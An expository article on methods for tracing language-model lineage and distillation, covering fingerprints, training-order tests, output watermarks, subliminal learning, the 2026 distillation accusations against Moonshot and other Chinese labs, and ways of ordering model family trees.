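Morelli's method has a similar weakness, since a pupil could learn to draw ears as the master did. The problem is more serious for models, because a student model can learn from millions of its teacher's answers and pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on.

### Nemotron and Qwen

NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen's weights, some on Llama's and some on its own, so they help separate the effect of inherited weights from the effect of training on Qwen's output. Chang and colleagues compared them using the fingerprints from VAIL and Cisco introduced earlier. VAIL's method is behavioural but needs more than a model's text output. It runs fixed tokens through the model, records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and summarises how those scores depend on the input.

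For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues counted the Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 models and its 15 nearest in Cisco's catalogue of 184. Each figure in brackets is Qwen's share of those neighbours divided by its share of the whole catalogue, so chance would give 1.

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen neighbours by behaviour (VAIL) | Qwen neighbours by weights (Cisco) |
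|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (1.89) | 20.9% (1.74) |
| NVIDIA | 20.4% (1.37) | 11.9% (0.99) |
| Llama | 3.9% (0.26) | 0.0% (0.00) |

Both methods rank the three groups in the order expected from the documents. If Chang and colleagues had shuffled the models among the groups at random, they would have seen an ordering this clear about twice in 100,000 tries for VAIL and about once in 100,000 for Cisco.

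The averages are much less informative about any single model. For models built on Qwen's weights, Qwen models made up between 0% and 54% of the hundred nearest neighbours by behaviour, so at least one documented descendant had none. For models built on NVIDIA's own weights, the Qwen share ranged from 1% to 38%, so a model with a share of 25% could easily belong to either group.

Different behavioural methods can also disagree about the same model. VAIL's catalogue includes the Llama-based Nemotron that Bruckner found closest to Qwen, but Qwen models made up at most 18% of that model's neighbours, little more than their 14.9% share of the catalogue. Its choice of random words and numbers had apparently become more like Qwen's, while the broader pattern that VAIL measures had moved towards Qwen's much less or not at all.

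Chang and colleagues warn that such a fingerprint is "a similarity measure, not a causal reconstruction of training". Shared data, teachers, tokenizers and training goals could all produce the same similarity. The comparison models, from Google and Meta, had no documented Qwen weights, but Chang and colleagues did not verify that these models were independent of Qwen.

An investigator who has the weights can check whether the evidence from weights and the evidence from behaviour fit together. Shang, Li and colleagues, in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, measure how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and use test questions to measure how its knowledge changed. They then check whether the changes in knowledge add up as they should if one model came from the other. This test is stricter than checking for overall likeness, but someone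 who can only send prompts can't run it.

### Traces of the order of training

The Stanford researchers who compared the two Pythia models designed a test that can tell them apart. They named it after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and reused, on which traces of the older writing survive. Language models memorise some of their training text, and they retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A descendant of a model should therefore predict the later parts of that model's training data slightly better than the earlier parts.

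The developer takes a random sample of its training passages and notes the time $t_i$ at which the model saw each passage $x_i$. It obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage, and the probability from a reference model known to be unrelated, which corrects for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho\big(\log p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_i),\; t_i\big).$$

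If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's behaviour cannot depend on that order, even if the model trained on the same passages. The correlation should then be close to zero, and the p-value is exact. So the test needs no control models to estimate how much similarity shared data would create.

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for the unmodified models, and the test works only because the samples are so large. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 or more would occur by chance about 16% of the time. With a million, the probability is about $10^{-23}$.

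When tested against Pythia-1.4b's training order, the separately trained Pythia-1.4b-deduped gave a p-value of 0.96 and so showed no sign of descent. The fine-tuned model gave $7 \times 10^{-9}$, even though it had agreed with Pythia-1.4b on the next token less often than the deduped model had. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text.

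The test also exposed a probable labelling mistake. The published Pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no trace of the order of the deduplicated data, but matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$. EleutherAI therefore seems to have trained it on the original data, contrary to the model's documentation.

Ideally the suspect model's operator would supply probabilities, but the developer can estimate them from generated text. When the researchers had the 7-billion-weight OLMo generate a single token after each of three million passages, they still obtained a p-value of 0.00016. They estimated that testing GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices.

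Identifying a model from text that somebody has already posted is much harder. One version of the test looks for phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of training with the data in different orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but this version lost its power after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the amount of data used in the original training.

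A low p-value shows that the suspect depends on a particular training run, but not that anyone copied its weights. In principle, a student model could pick up a faint trace of the order of its teacher's training data from the teacher's text. Someone who repeated a published training run with the data in the same order would also produce a match without copying any weights.

The main practical obstacle is that few developers disclose their training data, let alone its order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* suggests that a developer could reveal the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could repeat the test. The developer would need to commit publicly to that order before querying the suspect model. Otherwise it could sort the passages by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them, present the result as its training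 order, and produce an extremely small p-value for an unrelated model.

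## Detecting distillation

Distillation is the hardest kind of lineage to establish, because a student may share no weights with its teacher and its behaviour can have more than one explanation. A model that writes like ChatGPT may have learned from ChatGPT, from another of ChatGPT's students, or from a recent copy of the web that includes ChatGPT's output.

Most published tests pick the teacher from a short list of models, on the assumption that the list includes it. This makes the problem easier than in a real dispute, where the teacher may be missing from the list or there may have been no teacher.

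### Wording and grammar

One might expect a student to write more like its teacher than like other models. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tested this in *Who Taught You That?* (2025) by training copies of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on text from five larger models: two versions of Llama 3, two Mistral models and Google's Gemma 2. Each student learned from one teacher to do one task, such as summarising news articles or answering common-sense questions.

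Similar wording was almost useless for identifying a student model's teacher. A classifier that used only similarity scores had an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. On one set of questions, a student of the smaller Llama 3 shared slightly more vocabulary with the larger Llama 3 than with its own teacher. Choosing the candidate teacher that assigns the student's text the highest probability didn't work either, because Gemma assigned an unusually low probability to summaries by its own student.

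Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old man slept" became "determiner, adjective, noun, verb", and collected the four-word patterns that the teachers used most. They trained a simple classifier on the teachers' writing to learn which patterns were typical of each teacher, then used it to match the students' writing to a teacher. It was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing.

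Much of the improvement seems to come from training a classifier rather than from using grammar. The same kind of classifier averaged 54% accuracy over the seven datasets when it used sequences of one to four actual words, against 60% when it used grammatical patterns. Even that six-point gap is uncertain, because the figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher leaves traces in a student's writing, but the method is a poor basis for an accusation, because it misidentifies the teacher for 40% of texts even when the right one is always on the list.

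### Students of image models

An investigator who has the student's weights can use them to design inputs for that student. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, do this for models that classify or generate images. For classifiers, they train a generator to produce images that the student classifies with confidence. They show the same images to each candidate teacher and choose the one whose output probabilities are closest to the student's. This requires neither the teachers' weights nor the original training data, but the investigator must be able to query every candidate.

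In one experiment, four classifiers with different architectures were trained on the same collection of small photographs, and each was distilled into students of all four architectures. Using 100 generated images, the method identified the right teacher for 87% of the students, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither shared data nor shared design can explain this result, because all the teachers learned from the same photographs and most students had a different architecture from their teacher. This makes the result more convincing than it would be for language models in general use.

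Once it used 50 comparisons, the method correctly identified the teacher of each of ten published text-to-image models from three candidates. It was harder to decide whether a particular pair of models were teacher and student. A separate test got 86% of 30 pairs right, but answering "no" every time would have scored 67%.

How well the method works depends on how much the student learned from the teacher. Shi and colleagues varied the weight of the teacher's answers relative to the correct labels in a student's training. When the teacher's answers had less than half the weight, the student could be as far from its teacher as from an independently trained model. The experiments did not cover language models, which are likely to be harder to test. A commercial chatbot's text may make up only a small part of a student's training, and it contains much less information than a full set of output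 probabilities.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

The most successful method for language models looks at what changed during training. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with a reference model, ideally the version that existed before the suspected distillation. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how well the two models predict them. If $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average prediction errors per token of the reference and the student (the negative logarithm of the probability each gives to the teacher's text), a candidate's score is

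$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S.$$

For example, suppose teacher A writes predictable text, on which the reference model's error is 0.60 and the student's is 0.55. On teacher B's less predictable text, the errors are 1.20 and 0.90. The student improves on the reference by 0.30 for B and only 0.05 for A, which points to B as the teacher. Comparing only the student's errors would instead point to A, because A's text is easier to predict.

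Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had distilled from three teachers, usually with about 1,000 examples each. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without the reference model, the same measurement pointed to the wrong teacher for every student of two of the teachers. In another experiment, the method identified the teacher after a student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

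The method also identified DeepSeek's R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of each of seven published student models, although nobody outside DeepSeek knew exactly how the company had trained six of them. It requires the student's output probabilities, so it does not work on a service that returns only text.

The method also needs a suitable reference model. For students of one teacher, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the researchers used a base model as the reference instead of one trained to follow instructions. Unusual instructions to the teacher can cause errors too. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 to write in a special format that the investigator would not know about, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of its four students.

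The teacher's text must also be the kind that the student learned from. R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and its students learned from both. When the method had only R1's final answers, it failed for all seven students. It did succeed with students of Llama 3.3, which writes no separate chain of reasoning, so the failure with R1 was probably due to the mismatch with what the students learned from rather than the lack of reasoning. This may limit the method's use on many commercial models, which show users only a summary of their reasoning or none of it.

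#### When the teacher may not be on the list

To decide whether any of the candidates was a student's teacher, Rawat and colleagues look at the gap between the two highest scores, since a true teacher should score well above the others. They conclude that a model was the teacher if it has the highest score on two separate sets of prompts and the gap is significantly larger than a threshold on both.

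The threshold is hard to set. A threshold that gave the correct answer in 86% of the controlled cases did so in only 54% of the cases with published models, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the results of two ways of setting it. To count false positives, the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of candidates and checked whether the method identified another model as the teacher.

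| Real teacher | Students detected | False positives, threshold set with this teacher's other students | False positives, threshold set with other teachers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The method ranks Llama 3.3 as the most likely teacher of all seven of its students, but the lead is usually too small to show that their teacher is on the list at all. The method is also much more likely to identify the wrong model as the teacher when the threshold comes from unrelated teachers. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model could reduce this risk by distilling some students itself and using them to set the threshold. In a similar test with the published students of R1, the method detected six of seven and produced no false positives when R1 was missing from the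 list.

#### Teachers that were once students

Rawat and colleagues then tested three models whose teachers were unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they used an earlier preview version as the reference, and R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. The dates fit, since R1 was released in January 2025, between the preview and the final version. This is the strongest of the three results because the reference was so close to the model being tested.

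For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Like o1, R1 also uses characters outside the basic English set unusually often. Student models that Rawat and colleagues distilled from o1 picked up this trait, but three Gemma models not expected to have learned from o1 also showed it weakly, so the researchers treat it only as a clue.

In the third case, the highest-ranking teachers for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, were two Chinese models, R1 and the QwQ preview. OpenAI may have distilled them, but the three models could also be alike because they all learned from OpenAI's o1. The researchers also had no good reference and had to use GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They regard the result as highly uncertain.

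The paper leaves open what would happen if one model wrote the answers and another reworded them before training. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

### Marking outputs for students to absorb

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by marking its model's text in advance. In the standard scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens of the text determine a "green list", a random half of the vocabulary that changes at each step. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers will not notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text will also learn to favour them, and the developer can use the key to test for this preference.

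The older method raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that make little sense in context. This can damage the teacher's answers without teaching the student much. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose the tokens that should have the most effect on a student. They don't know in advance who will copy the model, so they use another small model as a stand-in for the student. If the stand-in gives token $t$ a probability of $q_t$, and gives the green list a total probability of $L$, the change to the teacher's score for $t$ is proportional to

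$$\Delta_t = q_t(g_t - L),$$

where $g_t$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. The table gives an example with four possible tokens, of which A and D are green, so $L = 0.55$.

| Token | Green? | Stand-in's probability | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.50 | +1 | +0.225 |
| B | No | 0.30 | 0 | −0.165 |
| C | No | 0.15 | 0 | −0.083 |
| D | Yes | 0.05 | +1 | +0.023 |

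The older method promotes the unlikely token D as strongly as A, while the new one concentrates on A and also discourages B, the most likely token that isn't green. Xu and colleagues derive the formula by asking how much training on each token would raise the stand-in's total probability for the green list. To make this quick to calculate, they assume that training on one token has no side effects on the scores of the others, which is only approximately true of real models.

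To test a suspect, the developer has it continue $n$ passages and finds the share $s$ of its next tokens that are green. A model that never learned from marked text should choose green tokens half the time. A conservative p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(s - 0.5)^2}.$$

If 52% of the tokens are green, $p$ is 0.45 for 1,000 passages and about 0.0003 for 10,000. Like the test based on the order of training data, this test needs no control models, because the key is random. Here too, the developer must commit to the key before testing the suspect.

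Xu and colleagues tested both methods on a teacher that solved school mathematics problems. In the most realistic version, the student was a different model from the stand-in, and the developer could see only the text it generated. At a cut-off that produced no false positives among 100 unmarked students, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the older method 24%. The researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the results, but a developer making an accusation would have to choose one beforehand.

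At these settings the teacher solved only about two-thirds of the problems, compared with about 80% when the mark was lighter. Few companies would accept that loss of accuracy for ordinary customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking answers only when a stream of requests looks like an attempt to copy the model. A student trained on a mix of marked and unmarked answers will have a weaker mark, and Rawat and colleagues cite research in which later training weakened or removed such marks.

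Finding the watermark in a model would show that the model had learned from watermarked text, but not necessarily that its developer had collected that text deliberately, because customers may have posted some of it online. Using a separate key to watermark answers sent to suspicious accounts would help, because a student model with that key's watermark probably learned from those answers.

### Subliminal learning

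Student models can also acquire traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a student on what remained. The student's preference for owls increased, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

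A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with weights $\theta_0$, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount $v$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jv$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J v$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

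$$v^\top(\eta J^\top J v) = \eta \lVert Jv \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights whenever the two outputs differ, and never away from them, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the argument no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, so only experiments can show how far the effect extends in practice.

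A developer who filters a teacher's text for unwanted content may still pass on the teacher's traits if the student shares the teacher's base. An investigator who finds an odd trait in both models, with no trace of it in the training text, has some evidence of a common base as well as of distillation. If the models have different bases, not finding the trait is poor evidence against distillation. The calculation also suggests that distilling one sibling into another may move the student's weights towards its teacher's, which could lead an investigator comparing weights to mistake the pair for parent and child.

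### Moonshot, Claude and Kimi K3

Companies that run commercial models can also use their account logs to show that somebody collected a model's outputs. To establish that a developer used those outputs to train a particular model, an investigator needs evidence from that model or the developer's records.

Distillation, like a painter's apprenticeship, leaves evidence both in records and in the style of the work. A contract can prove that a pupil worked in a master's studio, but only the pupil's pictures show how much of the master's style the pupil adopted. Without records, a similar style is weaker evidence of distillation than of apprenticeship, because far more developers can obtain a chatbot's text than painters could enter a master's studio.

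Logs have been central to the accusations against Chinese developers. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Rawat and colleagues' tentative results for R1, which come from the model rather than from logs, are consistent with that claim.

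On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of distilling Claude. It said the three companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published the article.

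Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, because technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. It adds that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If the attribution is right, so many exchanges made through fraudulent accounts are hard to explain as ordinary product testing. But outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

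#### The claim about Fable

The US government made a broad accusation of its own in April, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios made a much more specific one, alleging that Moonshot had carried out large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

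Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless". Some also objected that a model's outputs are not copyrighted, which is a separate question from whether Moonshot used them. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected the claim and insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently.

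Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. If those dates are right, Fable's public release came too late to influence most of K3's training, since nobody could train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in two weeks.

The timing does not rule out a last round of fine-tuning, which can be short. Rawat and colleagues' much smaller student models improved after training on about 1,000 answers. Moonshot would still have had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result within a fortnight, and Chow found that researchers disagreed about whether it could have. The timing makes the claim about Fable less plausible, but it does not affect the February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude.

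More evidence of collection came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named Moonshot and five other Chinese companies in a joint warning. MeriTalk reports the agencies' estimate that the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The numbers of tokens and interactions cannot establish that claim, because it concerns how the companies used the outputs.

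Two days later, news outlets covered Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of distillation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

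#### How to test Kimi K3

K3's weights are public, so a direct test should be possible. Investigators could use an earlier Kimi model as the reference and check whether K3's predictions improved more for Fable's text than for text from other models. Anthropic could run a stronger test, because it has Fable's full reasoning and knows which answers it sent to the suspicious accounts. It could compare those answers with similar ones from Fable that nobody outside the company received. If K3 predicted the answers sent to the accounts unusually well, and the earlier Kimi model did not, Fable's general style could not explain the difference.

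Even this test could miss distillation. Moonshot might have reworded the answers or used only a few of them. The earlier Kimi model may also be a poor reference, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was already collecting Claude's outputs before K3. If that model had learned from an older Claude, it might already predict Fable's text well, which would reduce K3's measured improvement.

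## Which model came first, and how family trees are drawn

Most tests of relatedness give the same score whichever model comes first, so a high score cannot show which of two models is the parent, or whether both came from a third. Control models do not help, because they only show how rare such a score is among unrelated pairs. To put two models in order, an investigator needs either a trace that passes from parent to child but not back, or a third model to compare them with. Manuscript scholars have tried both approaches.

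### Errors that only one copy has

S is the oldest of the three main manuscripts of Seneca's satire, but Chiesa shows in Roelli's handbook that the other two, V and L, do not descend from it. In a line about the emperor's dice box, Seneca wrote "missurus erat resonante", but S has the meaningless "missurus fratrae sonante". V and L have the correct words, which their copyists could hardly have recovered from S. V has errors of its own that rule it out as the ancestor of L, and L is too recent to be the ancestor of S or V.

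The German classicist Paul Maas turned this reasoning into a rule, which Paolo Trovato sets out in another chapter of Roelli's handbook. Manuscript B can descend from manuscript A only if B has all of A's significant errors and at least one more. If each has errors the other lacks, neither descends from the other, and any errors they share must come from a lost source. The rule works only for errors that copyists could not correct, because a corrected error would make a real descendant look independent.

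Ogawa and colleagues apply almost the same rule to models, with training tasks in place of errors. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it gives to that task's training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. One of their two methods, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model clearly improves on the base model. A model's parent should be the model whose list is the same but missing one task.

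Their main method, TRACE-Edge, gives a score to every possible parent. Let $\delta_\tau(f \to m)$ be the average change per token, from model $f$ to model $m$, in the log-probability of the examples for task $\tau$. If $f$ is the parent of $m$, one task should show a large increase and the others almost no change. The score is

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\big),$$

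where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two highest changes and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, which raises the mathematics examples by 0.8, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, which raises the translation examples by 0.5.

| Proposed link | Mathematics | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model → translation model (true) | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
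| Base model → translation model | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Translation model → mathematics model | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The true link has the highest score, and the reversed link has the lowest. But if the gain in mathematics had been 1.2, the base model would have scored 0.7, more than the true parent. The formula scores a grandparent above a parent whenever the earlier task's gain is more than twice the later one's. This could easily happen in practice, since Ogawa's team found that one mathematics dataset produced far larger gains than the other tasks.

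They tested both methods on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had trained themselves. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the right parent. The first column is for an investigator who has the actual training examples, and the second is for one who has only similar examples.

| Method | Training examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
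| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Tree based on next-token agreement | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Guess that every model came directly from the base | 0.32 | 0.32 |

TRACE-Edge's lead in the second column is small compared with the variation between trees. The drop from the first column seems to come mainly from inherited traces. The researchers could detect 92% of the tasks a model's ancestors had learned when they used the training examples, but only 46% when they used similar examples. An inherited trace that has faded causes the same problem as an error a copyist has corrected.

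Both methods also require the investigator to know every task used in the tree and to have every model in it. The main results assume that the investigator knows the base model. A company might meet these conditions when it audits a contractor that has handed over its training records, but they will rarely hold for an undocumented model on a public website.

### Comparing three at a time

Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk who worked on a new edition of the Latin Bible in the 1920s, wanted to classify manuscripts without first deciding which readings were errors, because calling a reading an error already assumes something about what the author wrote. So he only counted agreements, taking three manuscripts at a time. Suppose A sometimes agrees with B against C, and sometimes with C against B, but B and C never agree against A. Then A lies between the other two. Quentin could link more manuscripts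 into a chain by repeating this comparison.

The chain does not show the direction of copying, however. If A lies between B and C, A may be the source of both, or it may be a copy of one and the source of the other. To find the starting point, Quentin had to go back to judging which readings were errors.

Witness Overlap, the method that Li and colleagues propose, also compares three items at a time. It starts with two models known to be parent and child, A and B, and adds a third model from the same family, the witness $W$. Treating each model's weights as a point in space, it measures

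$$\mathrm{overlap}(A; B, W) = \frac{\langle B - A,\; W - A\rangle}{\lVert B - A\rVert\,\lVert W - A\rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle at A between the directions to B and to $W$. It then measures the same thing from B, and takes the model with the lower overlap to be the parent.

The idea is that separate fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in unrelated directions. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0), the child at (1, 0) and the witness, another child of the same parent, at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the other two models are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. The directions from the child to the other two are 45 degrees apart, so their overlap is 0.71. The parent correctly gets the lower score.

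The rule can fail if the child has barely changed from its parent. If the child's update is a tenth as large as the witness's and the cosine between the two updates is 0.1, the overlap is 0.1 at the parent and 0 at the child, so the rule picks the wrong model. In general, the rule works when $\rho < \lambda/2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two updates and $\lambda$ is the size of the child's update divided by the size of the witness's.

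In a triangle, the larger of two angles is opposite the longer side, so for any one table of weights the rule amounts to choosing whichever model is closer to the witness. (The full method averages the overlaps over many tables, so that a few tables with very large changes don't decide the result.) In the failed example, the child happened to move very slightly towards the witness.

The test therefore depends heavily on the choice of witness. Suppose the witness is a descendant of the child, at (1, 1) in the first example. The overlap is now 0.71 at the parent and 0 at the child, so the rule reverses the true order. Like Quentin's comparison, the test finds the model in the middle, which is the parent only if the witness did not descend from the child. Using more witnesses may not help. If a company secretly builds a popular model from an obscure one, nearly all the known relatives may be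 descendants of the popular model, and the test would identify the popular model as the original whichever of those descendants was the witness.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. It put parent and child in the right order 95.3% of the time with a single witness and 99.4% with the average of all available witnesses. The typical cosine between two updates was below 0.001, so the assumption that fine-tuning runs go in unrelated directions seems sound for most published models.

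Most of the errors came from cases that the geometry predicts. One model had changed so little that a witness's update was almost 100,000 times as large. Three Qwen models from different publishers had nearly identical updates, which caused six of the 73 errors. The rule also failed for OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT when the witness was OpenThinker-Agent-v1. Both are listed in the data as direct children of the same base model. But "SFT" usually stands for supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of training, so OpenThinker-Agent-v1 may well descend from the SFT model.

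That example also shows a weakness in the 95.3% figure. The test was scored against what publishers had declared on Hugging Face, where a grandchild can easily be listed as a child. Such mistakes would not usually change which model is older, so the figure is still good evidence about order. It is much weaker evidence about the disputes in which somebody would want to use the test, because people rarely argue about the order of the pairs tested, each of which consisted of a base model and a model that its publisher openly described as derived from it.

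The method can also help to distinguish a parent and child from siblings. Siblings should both have high overlaps, because neither is in the middle. With a cut-off chosen on other families, this test had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A company accused of copying a rival's model may well answer that both started from the same open model, and this accuracy is too low to settle that dispute.

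In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained five chains of three models, each model made from the one before, and used a related score to recover the order of every chain. They had to specify which model was the base. The method also subtracts weights position by position, so it works only on models of the same shape whose hidden units are in the same order.

### From pairs to whole trees

An investigator draws a tree for a whole family using the two steps that Quentin separated, finding the links and finding the starting point, or root. The root determines the direction of every link, because each one points away from it.

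The first step can be easy with access to the weights. Ogawa and colleagues found every true link in the trees from their own experiments by joining the models so that the total distance between linked weights was as small as possible. Conditions were favourable, since no model was missing and every fine-tuning run used the same settings.

MoTHer, which Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen published in 2025, also uses distances between weights to place the links. To find their direction it uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For $n$ weights $w_i$ with mean $\bar{w}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

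$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{w_i - \bar{w}}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few very large weights can raise it well above that. Unlike a distance, kurtosis is a property of one model, so it can be higher in either the parent or the child. MoTHer assumes that kurtosis changes steadily in one direction as training continues. The method then chooses the set of arrows that forms the best tree overall.

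The assumption seems unreliable for language models. When Li and colleagues tried MoTHer on their 16 families, kurtosis gave the right order for 74.4% of the pairs, but for only 53.3% of the pairs whose child model had been through reinforcement learning or similar training. The full MoTHer method found the root of three families, while a version of Witness Overlap that compares only the main directions of each update found the root of all 16. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but the gap is large. An investigator might do better by using weight distances to place the links and Witness Overlap to find the root.

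Without the weights, even the shape of the tree is harder to recover. PhyloLM (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2025) measures how similar the models' generated text is and applies neighbour joining, a method biologists use to draw trees of species. The resulting tree has no root, so it does not show which branch is oldest. It also places every model at the tip of a branch and puts unnamed ancestors at the junctions. Llama 2 and a model fine-tuned from it would therefore appear as two tips, and the tree could not show that Llama 2 was the parent. LLM DNA, which compares models by what they compute, also uses symmetric scores, so it has the same difficulty showing which model came first.

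### Models with more than one parent

All these methods assume that each model has one parent. Manuscript scholars found long ago that the same assumption was often false for manuscripts, because a copyist could combine readings from two of them, which scholars call contamination.

A contaminated copy is confusing because it shares some of the errors of each source but not all of either's. A careful copyist may even have used each source to correct the other, leaving few errors. Chiesa warns that such a copy can look like the best of all the manuscripts, which tempts an editor to put it at the top of the tree when it belongs at the bottom. Maas thought the problem insoluble, writing that "no specific has yet been discovered against contamination", where "specific" means a remedy.

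Merged models can mislead an algorithm in the same way. For example, a base model might be at (0, 0), two fine-tuned versions at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a merged model that averages those two versions at (0.5, 0.5). The merged model is 0.71 from each of the others, which are all at least 1 apart. A method that links the closest models will therefore join all three to the merged one. With the base as the root, the tree will show the two fine-tuned models as children of the merged model, when they are its parents.

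Witness Overlap also gets this case wrong. It picks the model with the lowest average overlap as the root, so here it chooses the merged model (−0.33) over the base (0.47). By the same arithmetic, the base would score lowest again only if the set included at least three more of its children, with updates of similar size in unrelated directions.

Li and colleagues tested merged models, and with one witness they placed the merged model below the base about 96% of the time. But none of the sets they used to test root-finding contained the two models that had been merged, so they did not test the hardest case. They also did not try to identify those two models.

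An investigator who has the base and all the parents can often work out how someone made the merged model. Subtract the base from every model. If the merged model is a weighted average, what remains of it is

$$M - P = \alpha_A (A - P) + \alpha_B (B - P),$$

where $P$ is the base and $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the two shares. Fitting this equation to millions of weights gives the shares very precisely, as long as the parents' updates point in different directions. The signs of the shares also help to show which of the three models is the merged one. In the example, $M = 0.5A + 0.5B$, but the same relationship can be written as $A = 2M - B$. An ordinary average has no negative shares, so $M$ is the likely mixture.

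If a parent is missing, the equation will leave part of the merged model unexplained. Further training after the merge would do the same, and the size of the unexplained part alone does not show which happened. An investigator who finds that A explains half of the update can still conclude that A was probably a source, without knowing where the rest came from.

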